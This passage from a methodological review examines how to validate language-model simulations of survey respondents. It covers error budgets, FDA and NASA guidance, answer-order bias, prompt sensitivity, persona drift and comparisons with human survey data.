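Despite these gaps, the validation formula from fluid dynamics works for a survey question. Suppose 58% of 1,000 simulated respondents support a policy, and 52% of 1,000 real people do. Suppose also that rewording the prompt shifts the simulated figure by about 2 points, as a standard deviation. The comparison error is:

E = 58 − 52 = 6 points

The numerical uncertainty is the standard error of the simulated share, 1.6 points. The input uncertainty is the 2 points from wording, and the measurement uncertainty is the standard error of the human share, also 1.6 points. The validation uncertainty is then:

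u_val = √(1.6² + 2² + 1.6²) ≈ 3 points

The modeling error is probably 6 ± 6 points, or between about 0 and 12. The simulation therefore probably overstates support, but the error could be trivial or serious. More simulated respondents would barely help, since even 100,000 would only reduce u_val to about 2.6. Also averaging over 16 prompt wordings would reduce it to about 1.7, if their effects are independent. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty would then come from the human survey, and only surveying more people could reduce it.

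The calculation covers sampling error in the human survey but not the possibility that people who declined to take part hold different views, so the true u_D is larger. It also assumes that both figures concern the same population, wording and date. A researcher can't subtract 6 points from the result for another question, because the error there may differ in size or even in sign.

For a campaign that only needs to know whether a majority supports the policy, the 6-point error doesn't matter here, but it would have produced a false majority if true support had been 48%.

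### How the FDA and NASA treat AI models

The FDA's 2023 guidance on device simulations excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a silicon sample. The agency's closest publication is a draft for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which proposes seven steps. The first three, covering the question of interest, context of use and model risk, are the same as for devices. The other four are to plan how to establish the model's credibility, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate.

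In a footnote, the FDA credits ASME's V&V 40 for the ideas in the first three steps and acknowledges that ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models. From step four on, the FDA asks for a description of the model's architecture, the data that went into it, and how the company trained and evaluated it, instead of checks on meshes and solvers. Machine-learning researchers often call the data they use to choose between versions of a model "validation" data. To avoid confusion, the FDA calls this tuning, because it happens while the model is still under development.

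Two invented examples show how the risk rating works. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials observed every participant in a clinic for 24 hours. The company now wants an AI model alone to decide who can go home. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. For Drug B, an AI system uses images to check the fill level of every vial, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. An error would still be serious, but the model's influence is low, so the risk is medium.

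A company that relies only on a silicon sample resembles the maker of Drug A in this respect, and one that also surveys some real customers resembles the maker of Drug B. The human survey lowers the model's influence but doesn't improve the model. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists lowering the influence as one of the remedies when the evidence for a model falls short at step seven.

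The FDA's draft guidance is not binding, and it concerns the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, not people's opinions. In mid-2026 the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page and the US health department's index of FDA guidance both still listed it as a draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left, which makes the pace of its AI work hard to predict.

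NASA (2026) added a section on AI models to the handbook for its simulation standard. Under that section, the standard should generally apply where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, but may be less applicable to chatbots, image generators and notetakers that only support an engineer's work. Another passage puts generative AI tools outside the handbook's scope. A silicon sample is a generative tool that predicts the responses of a real population, so the handbook is ambiguous about it. The model's purpose seems the better guide to whether the standard applies, because the passage on scope is part of a warning against giving confidential data to commercial tools.

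According to NASA, analysts can often evaluate an AI model much like any other statistical model. They should report where the training data came from, explain their modeling choices, and test the model on independent data. NASA considers data curation perhaps the most significant part of the evidence. Analysts should show that they had enough data to fit every parameter, that the data covered unusual as well as normal conditions, and that they looked for coincidental patterns.

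Researchers who rent a commercial language model cannot show any of this. NASA concedes that it may be impossible to examine such a model or its training data, and that even "open" models often come without the data. Validation then depends almost entirely on the independent test, and it is hard to establish that the test is independent when the training text may include the survey in question.

No published work appears to apply ASME's or NASA's credibility factors one by one to simulated survey respondents. The closest attempts concern other kinds of simulation. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested a simulation in which language models play institutions, such as AI companies, a regulator and investors, while 51 groups of consumers follow fixed rules. They used a framework by the simulation scholar Robert Sargent that assesses the soundness of the concept,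 the program, the data and the output separately. They can also replace the language models with simple rules to see how much a result depends on them. This check would suit a simulated survey too, where the replacement could be an ordinary statistical model of the same demographics. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions, and no part of it imitates a person answering a questionnaire.

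### The arguments in principle

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, base their argument on the history of agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals interact and the researcher studies the resulting patterns. Modelers often chose the rules by intuition, and a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce almost any pattern. Other researchers could rarely replicate the results, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Language models make the individuals more lifelike but add opacity, random variation and cultural bias. They may also repeat social science findings from their training data, which then look like results of the simulation. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the field and found that many studies relied on face validity, meaning that the behavior looked right.

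Much of this applies less to surveys. Each respondent in a silicon sample usually answers alone, so small differences don't grow as they do when agents react to one another. Researchers can also compare the answers directly with those of real people, and random variation in the answers is ordinary sampling error. The objections about bias and repeated findings still apply, however lifelike the answers are.

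A different objection is that the realism itself gets in the way. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, start from the Bass model, a classic account of how a new product spreads:

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)] · [1 − F(t)]

Here F(t) is the share of people who have already adopted the product, and f(t) is the share who adopt it next. The parameter p is the influence of advertising, and q is the influence of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, adoption starts at 1% of people a year and reaches about 4% a year once half the population has the product. If real sales take off sooner, the modeler raises p, which represents a stronger influence of advertising.

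Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the formula with 100 language-model consumers who talk to each other. One conversation has to represent a year of contact. The modeler has to cut off small talk, supply a memory, and keep each consumer consistent while letting its opinions change. The simulation produces a curve and a large amount of text, but it has no p or q to adjust if the curve is wrong, so the modeler can only rewrite prompts by trial and error.

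The argument is strong if the purpose is to explain how adoption spreads, but much weaker if the purpose is prediction, since a company may not care why a forecast works. Zeng and colleagues accept this distinction, rating language models as weak for explanation but mixed for prediction. They think the models can predict individual behavior in well-defined contexts, especially where there are few possible actions. A survey question with five options fits that description closely.

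Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces much of the disagreement to whether a model that nobody understands can be good evidence. Reliabilists hold that an opaque process is justified if its record shows that it usually works. Their opponents object that a flawed procedure can also produce correct results, so researchers have to examine the mechanism. Some opponents would accept a language model as a model of the mind only if its processing resembles human thought. Flórez Sánchez regards language models as exploratory tools that must be used alongside other methods.

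Engineers use both kinds of justification, comparing outputs and asking whether the equations suit the alloy. Researchers mostly can't make the second kind of check on a silicon sample. This does little harm when the new question closely resembles those in the tests. But a track record covers only the conditions in which it was compiled, and the further a researcher moves from them, the more it would help to know the mechanism.

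Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They name five obstacles, all of which they call tractable: too little diversity, bias, sycophancy (answers that aim to please), "alienness" (human-looking answers from unhuman processes) and poor generalization to new contexts. Their main premise is that most studies have used only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy, so early failures are weak evidence of the method's limits. For now they recommend using simulations in pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm.

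The first three obstacles have specific proposed remedies, such as putting interviews in the prompt or asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a role. The proposals for alienness and generalization are weaker and partly consist of reassessing as the technology improves. Those two obstacles matter most to an engineer because they determine whether a tested model can be trusted on an untested question.

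*LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from a list of measured gaps. The evidence is uneven. Low scores in medical diagnosis and smaller profits than human traders show a lack of skill, but simulating ordinary people doesn't require that skill. Much of the evidence also comes from GPT-4, which is several generations old. A more relevant finding is that personas accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's judgments on annotation tasks. This could mean that the model uses personas poorly, or that demographics are weak predictors of those judgments.

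*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what researchers claim from these simulations. It argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona", with less variety than a real population. Of the 21 studies reviewed, most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked the variance, and most of those found too little. The paper recommends validating more thoroughly the more the research question depends on differences between people, reporting the variance alongside the mean, and claiming only qualitative, group-level patterns when the variance is too small.

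Suppose half of a population rates a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, while every simulated respondent rates it 3. The means are equal, but a government that relied on them would miss how divided the population is. A company that only needs the average rating would lose nothing, so the restriction to qualitative patterns is too strict for that use. The company needs evidence that the average is right, which a realistic spread of answers would not provide.

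## Are the simulation's inputs sound and its answers stable?

Researchers can find many faults in a simulated survey before comparing it with human answers. They can count the answers the software failed to parse, repeat the same prompt, reverse the answer options, reword the question, switch models, and inspect the personas. Engineers would call these checks verification plus a check on the inputs. If the result changes a lot between runs that should agree, it depends on arbitrary choices, and a human survey to test it is hardly worth paying for.

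### Missing answers and random variation

Some prompts return nothing usable because the model refuses, picks an option that doesn't exist, or breaks the format the software expects. The test is to count these cases separately for each group of personas. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with attention problems. The study lost 0.8% of 5,000 short runs and 1.2% of 4,000 longer conversations to failed connections or malformed questionnaires. A benchmark built on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which the next section covers, also counts invalid answers.

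Losses this small matter little if they fall evenly across groups. But suppose 500 simulated respondents support a policy and 500 oppose it, and the model refuses to give 2% of the supporting answers and 20% of the opposing ones. The software records 490 supporters and 400 opponents, so support appears to be 55% instead of 50%.

A simulated answer can also depend on how the software obtains it. The software can read the probability of each option label, or let the model write a reply and then classify it. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares such methods and cites evidence that the most probable first token often doesn't match the model's open-text answer.

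Researchers measure random variation by running the same prompt repeatedly. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) held 25 conversations with each simulated student under identical instructions. After four turns, the ratings of the student's symptoms had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 54. Some of this variation came from the second model, which played the student's friend. Averaging the 25 conversations cuts the typical error to about 0.9 points.

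### Order and labels of the answer options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 25 questions from a US census survey. The models were given no persona. The options were labeled A, B and so on, and the probability of each label was read off as the model's answer. People's answers are spread much more evenly on some of these questions than on others. They split almost evenly on sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both.

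The researchers traced this to a preference for the label A, which they measured as:

A-bias = P(model picks A) − 1/k

Here k is the number of options, and the probability is an average over different option orders. An unbiased model scores 0. Every model had substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer had the most.

Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for. If A is "male", 80% of the simulated population is male, and swapping the options makes 80% female. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which looks right for sex but would be absurd for a question about childbirth. Real models behaved in much the same way. After the researchers averaged over the orders, models without assistant training gave nearly uniform answers to every question. Such a model seems to represent whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, and researchers could mistake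 this resemblance for a shared outlook.

Newer tests give a mixed picture:

- *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in models, reports that reversing the options raised the average answer by only 0.03 points, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.13. An average across models can hide opposite shifts in individual ones, however.
- *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four orders on models with personas. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were sensitive to the order, and those with 70 billion or more were robust.
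- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found an average shift of about 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a model with about 3.5 billion parameters.
- *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reversed the option labels for 256 simulated respondents to the European Social Survey. The answer distributions moved by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.12 for a model fine-tuned on single questions and 0.11 for the paper's own method. This measure is 0 when two distributions are identical. A yes-no question whose support moves from 70% to 30% has a divergence of 0.12 bits.

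The problem has shrunk in large models but not in small or fine-tuned ones, which researchers can most easily store and rerun. *QSTN* (2025), a software tool, automates the checks by reversing options, changing labels or removing the "don't know" option. A common remedy is to reverse the options for half the sample and average the results. This cancels a preference for one position, but the average for a model that ignores the content of the options will still be near the middle.

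### Prompt wording

A campaign that tests two messages on simulated voters needs to know whether a difference in responses comes from the messages or from incidental wording. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, wrote 50 paraphrases of "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" and asked simulated shoppers whether they would be interested in the product. They then split the paraphrases in half and treated the two sets as competing messages. Both sets describe the same product, so a sound test at the usual 5% level should report a difference in about 5% of trials.

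The sign test, a standard method that counts how many people favor each message, did far worse. With 10 shoppers, it found a false difference in roughly 20% to 30% of trials for six of the ten models. With 50 shoppers, the rate was between 54% and 72% for seven of them. Because one model produces all the shoppers' answers, a paraphrase such as "trainers" tends to push them all in the same direction. The sign test assumes the shoppers are independent, so adding more of them makes a difference caused only by wording more likely to appear statistically significant.

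Helm and Priebe's alternative treats each paraphrase as one piece of evidence. For paraphrase j, they calculate the average difference between the two messages across all shoppers, d_j, and then average these over the M paraphrases:

T = (1/M) Σ d_j

Next they randomly flip the sign of each d_j, recalculate T, and repeat many times. If the messages are equivalent, the real T should be typical of the recalculated values. The p-value is the share of recalculated values at least as far from zero as the real T. With 50 shoppers, this test gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of trials for every model whose answers varied.

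The test works best with many paraphrases. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots using a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the test always detected the difference with 20 paraphrases asked 5 times each, but in only 49% of trials with 5 paraphrases asked 20 times each, which takes the same number of queries.

Wording seems to matter less when the prompt contains a lot about the person. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models filled in missing answers for 100 survey participants after seeing half of each person's real answers. Four versions of the instruction to be a consistent respondent gave similar results. Helm and Priebe's shoppers were described by only five demographic traits, which leaves more room for the wording to affect their answers.

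### Choice and version of the model

In the comparison of sneakers with boots, Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model favored sneakers, while Alibaba's Qwen model of the same size favored boots. Because changing only the model reversed the result, Helm and Priebe recommend repeating a study on several models before acting on its findings.

Answers can also differ between versions of the same model. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, 2026) had three dated versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo rate, as a man and as a woman, how much claims about abortion could harm specific groups. On a six-point scale, the simulated women's average rating exceeded the simulated men's by 3.4 points in the June 2023 version, 2.1 in the November 2023 version and 2.4 in the January 2024 version. Researchers can detect such changes by recording the exact version and rerunning a fixed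 set of questions after each model update.

### Drift over a long conversation

A simulated student or customer has time to drift out of character in a long conversation, unlike a simulated respondent who answers one question per prompt. Leins and colleagues tested for this drift in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. Each model played a student with moderate or severe symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), chatting with a friend about school. Four models that had not seen the persona rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 after every fourth turn.

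Without correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method slowed it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the latest ratings with the early ones and write an instruction about whichever symptoms had faded. The method aimed to keep the simulated student at its own rating after four turns, so it preserved the simulation's initial portrayal of ADHD, which may not match a real student's symptoms.

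Asking a model whether it is still in character is not enough, because its behavior can change while its self-reports stay nearly the same. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked simulated students to fill in a symptom questionnaire during nine-exchange conversations, while other models rated the students' behavior. For students with severe symptoms, the self-reported score changed by 0.1 points out of 36, but the observed score fell by 4.0. When fixed questions kept returning to lessons, group work and homework, the observed score fell by only 0.1.

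A more innocent explanation for part of the decline is that a free conversation may move on to subjects that give the student no occasion to seem distracted. The fixed questions supply those occasions and may also prompt the behavior that the raters are looking for. A stable score under a script is therefore weak evidence of stability in an open conversation.

### Personas as inputs

Engineers measure a stent's struts before they simulate the stent. The equivalent for a silicon sample is to check that the personas resemble the population, which is easy to neglect when a language model writes the personas.

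Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, sampled 1,000 personas per US state from census data on age, sex and race. Language models then added detail by filling in facts such as income and occupation, adding subjective traits such as lifestyle and political views, or writing a free-form biography. The researchers asked each persona to choose between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 election.

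When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated both the personas and their votes, the plain census personas came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved left as the personas gained more invented detail, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, even though the real results were probably in the model's training data.

The formula for silicon sampling explains how this can happen. If B is the census background and D is the invented detail, then:

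P(V) = Σ P(V | B, D) · P(D | B) · P(B)

The census fixes P(B), the mix of backgrounds. But the model supplies P(D | B), the mix of beliefs and life stories among people of each background, and no data from real people constrain that mix. In one example from the paper, the model-written profile of a 27-year-old man in New York lists him as a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat, which all but settles his simulated vote.

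Li and colleagues found that the biographies were also markedly more positive in tone, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. They suggest that such cheerful, emotional profiles tilt the answers, which is plausible, but they did not test this by writing gloomier ones. The evidence that the invented detail itself tilts the answers is stronger, because the voting model and the question stayed the same while the personas changed, and the pattern recurred when six models voted on behalf of one another's personas.

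The bias extended beyond politics. Personas with more invented detail leaned toward a greener but more expensive car, and toward *La La Land* over *Transformers*. A carmaker could have noticed the problem before simulating any purchases by comparing the personas' politics, incomes and hardships with published survey figures.

### A quality check that needs few human answers

Neumann and colleagues designed two checks for deciding whether a simulation is worth a full human study. They tested the checks with 160 claims, some of them misinformation, about topics from sports to abortion. The simulated respondents rated each claim's potential harm to specific groups, as fact-checkers might do to decide what to review first.

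One check is logical consistency. The model rates a claim as a man, as a woman and as an average person. The average rating should lie between the other two:

μ_avg = q · μ_men + (1 − q) · μ_women, with q between 0 and 1

If men average 2 and women 4, a population average of 5 is impossible. The weak version of the test requires the population average to fall between the two group averages for a chosen share of the claims on a topic. The strong version also requires one value of q to fit every claim, since the proportion of men in a population doesn't change from claim to claim.

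The researchers report results for 96 combinations of model, topic and wording for the "average person" prompt. Only 12 passed the weak test when it had to hold for 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong test.

A model can fail the weak test by chance. If it gives a score of 3.0 for men and 3.1 for women, its score for the average person has to fall between those two numbers, and random variation can push it outside them. The strong test allows for this noise, so failing it is stronger evidence of a problem. Even those failures don't invalidate every silicon sample, because a researcher who simulates individuals and averages their answers never has to ask the model for an "average person".

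The other check is whether the results match stakeholders' expectations, such as that men and women should agree on claims like "a circle is round" and differ on abortion. The table shows how much higher women's average rating was than men's, starting with the largest gap on abortion. The figures for people come from a small survey of about 1,600 ratings and are derived from the differences Neumann and colleagues report.

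| Rated by | Abortion claims | Trivial claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, June 2023 | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, January 2024 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, November 2023 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| People | about 1.8 | about 0.0 |
| Titan | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |

No model met both expectations. The older GPT-3.5 versions produced false differences between men and women, and the others mostly failed to reproduce a real one. The models were judged by statistical significance, so GPT-4.1 fails on trivial claims because of a 0.12-point gap that hardly matters in practice. An engineer would set a tolerance in advance, but under any sensible tolerance the abortion results would still count against the newer models.

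After fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims, the last GPT-3.5 version passed the expectations check on every topic tested. But its pass rate on the weak consistency test fell to 19%, from 44% with prompting alone. Fixing one property of a simulation can damage another, so researchers should rerun all the checks after any change.

### Locating the error

*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReliMap, a method that splits a simulation into three layers. The base layer is the model's answers with no information about the person. The profile layer adds that information, and the population layer combines the individual answers. ReliMap needs human answers to show which layer to repair.

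The researchers tested eleven models on party preference, attitudes to immigration, religion, and Chinese social media reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated distribution to match the real one. In the base layer, error ranged from 13% to 83%, and larger models were not consistently more accurate.

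Adding profile information generally helped, but with diminishing returns. For the three survey topics, a fifth of the available attributes contained about half of the predictive information, so choosing the right facts about a person matters more than adding many.

Better predictions for individuals did not always improve the population result. In 26% of the steps that added information, one improved while the other got worse. In one such step on immigration, accuracy for individuals rose, but the simulated share answering "quite good" went from 35% to 44%, further from the real share of 31%.

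Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile say "yes". A model that always answers "yes" for them is right 60% of the time, while one that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) but reproduces the population's 60/40 split on average. A company that targets individual customers and a pollster who wants the overall share should therefore judge a simulation by different measures.

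In the population layer, the error leveled off above zero at around 50 to 100 simulated people, while larger samples of real answers kept getting closer to the true distribution.

### Stable answers that are wrong about people

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested simulated staff of security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks. Six models, including GPT-4o and two small Llama models, answered each survey ten times.

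In the first test, the models were given the roles, sectors and experience of six real professionals and answered as them. Repeated runs agreed only partly, and the answers had little or no similarity to the professionals' own. Six people are too few for validation. They also disagreed widely with one another, so a poor match to individuals is unsurprising.

In the other, more informative tests, the models had to reproduce the overall results of a published survey of 20 practitioners, and then those of an annual industry survey for eight years between 2017 and 2025. Each model's distributions were nearly identical from run to run, but they differed substantially from the human results and barely followed the changes in practitioners' answers over the years. In every year, a model's results differed least between its own runs, more from other models' results, and most from the human results.

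The design may have contributed to the gap. One prompt asked the model to imagine a whole group of experts at once, which could encourage moderate, similar answers, and most of the models are now old or small. But the runs agreed too closely for random variation to explain the gap.

Finding the modeling error requires comparing the simulation's answers with people's, because repeated runs and reworded prompts cannot reveal it. The smallest Qwen model in Helm and Priebe's study answered "yes" to every question about shoes. It would pass any repetition or paraphrasing test, even though its answers would be useless to a shoe company.

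## How closely do simulated survey answers match those of real people?

When prompted with only demographics, recent models come fairly close to the overall answers of US adults on familiar attitude questions. But they predict individual answers no better than a simple table of survey results, often exaggerate differences between groups, and combine answers in ways that real people rarely do. Adding a person's own interview and survey answers to the prompt improves individual predictions a lot and cuts most of the other errors by about half.

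"Match" therefore has at least four meanings, and a silicon sample can match the human reference data in one sense and fail in another.

| What should match | Measure | Example of a use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The overall distribution of answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence between the simulated and human distributions | Estimating how many people support a policy |
| Each person's answer | Accuracy, the share of answers that equal the person's own, compared with a baseline | Predicting what one customer wants |
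| Differences between groups | Stereotyping index, the extra variation in answers that group membership explains in the simulation | Choosing which group to address |
| The combination of answers within one respondent | Respondent coverage gap, the relative distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one | Finding types of voter or customer |

### The overall distribution of answers

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested the first three kinds of match in one study. The human data came from 10 questions in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of US adults, and 16 questions in the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The topics ranged from the death penalty and confidence in banks to corruption and the importance of God. For each question, the researchers gave the demographics of about 100 real respondents to four models: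 Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and versions of Llama with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

One style of prompt asked for the single answer the person would give, and the other asked for the probability of each possible answer. Asking for probabilities matched the overall distribution of real answers much more closely. On the US questions, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.017 when the three larger models gave probabilities. The smallest model reached 0.023, but the software could not use 57% of its replies. On the world values questions, asking for probabilities cut the divergence from a range of 0.23 to 0.38 to about 0.04 for the models that mostly gave valid replies.

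This is likely because a model asked for one answer usually gives the most common one for that profile, as it would at a low temperature, so minority opinions disappear. Averaging the reported probabilities over many profiles preserves them.

Chen and colleagues describe the lowest divergences as "essentially the human distribution", which is too generous for many uses. On a yes-no question that splits people about evenly, the divergence D is related to the gap d between the simulated and the real share by:

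D ≈ 0.72 × d²

A gap of 12 percentage points therefore gives a divergence of only 0.01, and a gap of 3 points gives less than 0.001. An average divergence of 0.011 is compatible with errors that no pollster would accept. Because it is an average over questions, the match was closer on some questions and worse on others. Chen and colleagues add that the models may have seen published results of these surveys during training, which would improve the overall match.

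Earlier studies also found that simulated answers match real averages reasonably well but are less convincing in detail. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers with people's answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions. The models' opinions matched those of some demographic groups better than others. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton et al., 2024) had ChatGPT adopt the personas of respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate its feelings toward social and political groups. Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, which is a loose tolerance, but the simulated answers varied less than the real ones.

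### Lost variety

Models newer than those Bisbee and colleagues used still produce less varied answers than real people do. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, gave GPT-5.4 fourteen demographic facts about each of 2,012 people in Singapore and simulated each person 30 times. The 27 questions were about immigration and whether acts such as theft or divorce can be justified.

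The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would have been within Bisbee and colleagues' tolerance. But the standard deviation of the simulated answers was, on average, only about 24% of the real one. For theft, bribery, terrorism and four other acts, the simulated answers averaged 1 ("never justifiable") on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.00, while real people averaged between 1.3 and 2.5.

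Some of the real variety on such questions may come from careless answers, for example by respondents who read the scale backwards. Carelessness is a less plausible explanation on immigration, where nearly every simulated respondent agreed that immigrants fill important job vacancies, while the real average was 1.24 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The exception was homosexuality, on which the simulated answers preserved up to 70% of the real standard deviation. Lam and colleagues suggest that the simulated answers vary more here because this is the one moral question on which Singaporeans are openly divided.

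Changing the procedure made little difference. Putting all the questions into one prompt halved the cost and gave results at least as good as asking them in small batches, but the answers varied just as little.

### Each person's answer

Demographics don't determine most of a person's opinions, so a simulation can't predict every individual answer correctly, and its accuracy means little without a baseline. Chen and colleagues built several baselines from half of the real respondents and tested them on the other half. The main one was a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, which for US respondents were education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people matched, the table used a broader group.

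| | US attitudes | World values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Most accurate language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Least accurate language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

On the US questions, the best model tied with the table, and logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, did better than both at 62.2%. On world values, every model scored 11 to 22 points below the table.

Exact matching is a strict test on a ten-point scale, because a prediction of 8 counts as wrong if the person answered 7. Chen and colleagues also measured the average distance between prediction and answer, and on world values the best model was off by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The model's error was only about 5% larger than the table's, which suggests that the models' predictions are often close to the right answer.

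The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the lookup table requires real answers to the same question. A company with a new question has no such table, so a model that could do as well as one would be useful. However, the models might do worse on new questions, since the GSS results have been public for decades and may have been in their training data.

Adding demographics to the prompt does not always improve the match. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B the same US survey questions with and without a persona of up to eight facts. Across more than 70,000 answers, the persona did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. The declines were concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. Both models are small,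 so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

### Digital twins and people's agreement with themselves

The prompts for digital twins contain far more information. Park and colleagues tested their simulations, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 GSS questions. They withheld each person's answer to the question being tested and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview or other GSS questions. When the same people answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers.

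Many researchers divide a simulation's accuracy by this retest figure:

normalized accuracy = accuracy / retest agreement

Nobody can expect a simulation to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat, so some studies divide the simulation's match rate by the rate at which people give the same answers on a retest. Retest agreement is always below 100%, so the division always raises the figure. The first version of Park and colleagues' study, from 2024, became known for a result of 85% calculated this way. In the revised version, simulations based on interviews matched 69.4% of answers, which is 87% of the retest figure.

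A simulation can get a high normalized score without any information about the individuals. Giving every person the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3% of the time, or 75% after normalization. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and the retest figure a simulation closes. The last column shows this measure, calculated from Park and colleagues' results.

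| Method | Accuracy | Divided by retest agreement | Share of the way from floor to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% | – |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short persona written by the participant | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
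| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Demographics alone bring simulated answers almost no closer to those of real people, as in Chen and colleagues' results, while two hours of interview close half the gap. The fine-tuned model, an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and a conventional statistical method both learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. The statistical method reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, and the prompted simulation did as well without such training.

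Retest agreement is not a true upper limit on a simulation's accuracy. Suppose a woman who supports a policy says "yes" 90% of the time and, through inattention, "no" the other 10%. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A simulation that always says "yes" matches her 90% of the time, so its normalized accuracy (accuracy divided by retest agreement) is 90/82, or about 110%.

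The benefit of rich prompts also depends on what is being measured. For scores on a personality questionnaire, the correlation between simulated and real people rose from 0.73 when prompts contained demographics to 0.86 when they contained interviews and surveys. The retest correlation was 0.95. In economic games played for real money, the richer prompts did not reduce the error. The simulated players' choices were also closer than people's to the choice that earns the most.

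Toubia and colleagues likewise had participants repeat 88 questions from 17 tasks, and found an average retest accuracy of 81.72%. This isn't directly comparable to Park and colleagues' 79.5% because the scoring is different. Yes-no answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, while numerical answers earn partial credit, equal to 1 minus the distance between the two answers as a fraction of the scale's range. If real answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 scores 75% on average. Interpreting twins' accuracy on Toubia and colleagues' dataset, Twin-2K-500, therefore requires a baseline from simple guessing on the same questions.

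Accuracy also may not show whether twins differ from one another in the way their human counterparts do. If 95% of people answer "yes", twins that all answer "yes" are 95% accurate but don't show which people answer "no". *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measured both accuracy and correlation when it put new questions to people in the dataset and to their twins.

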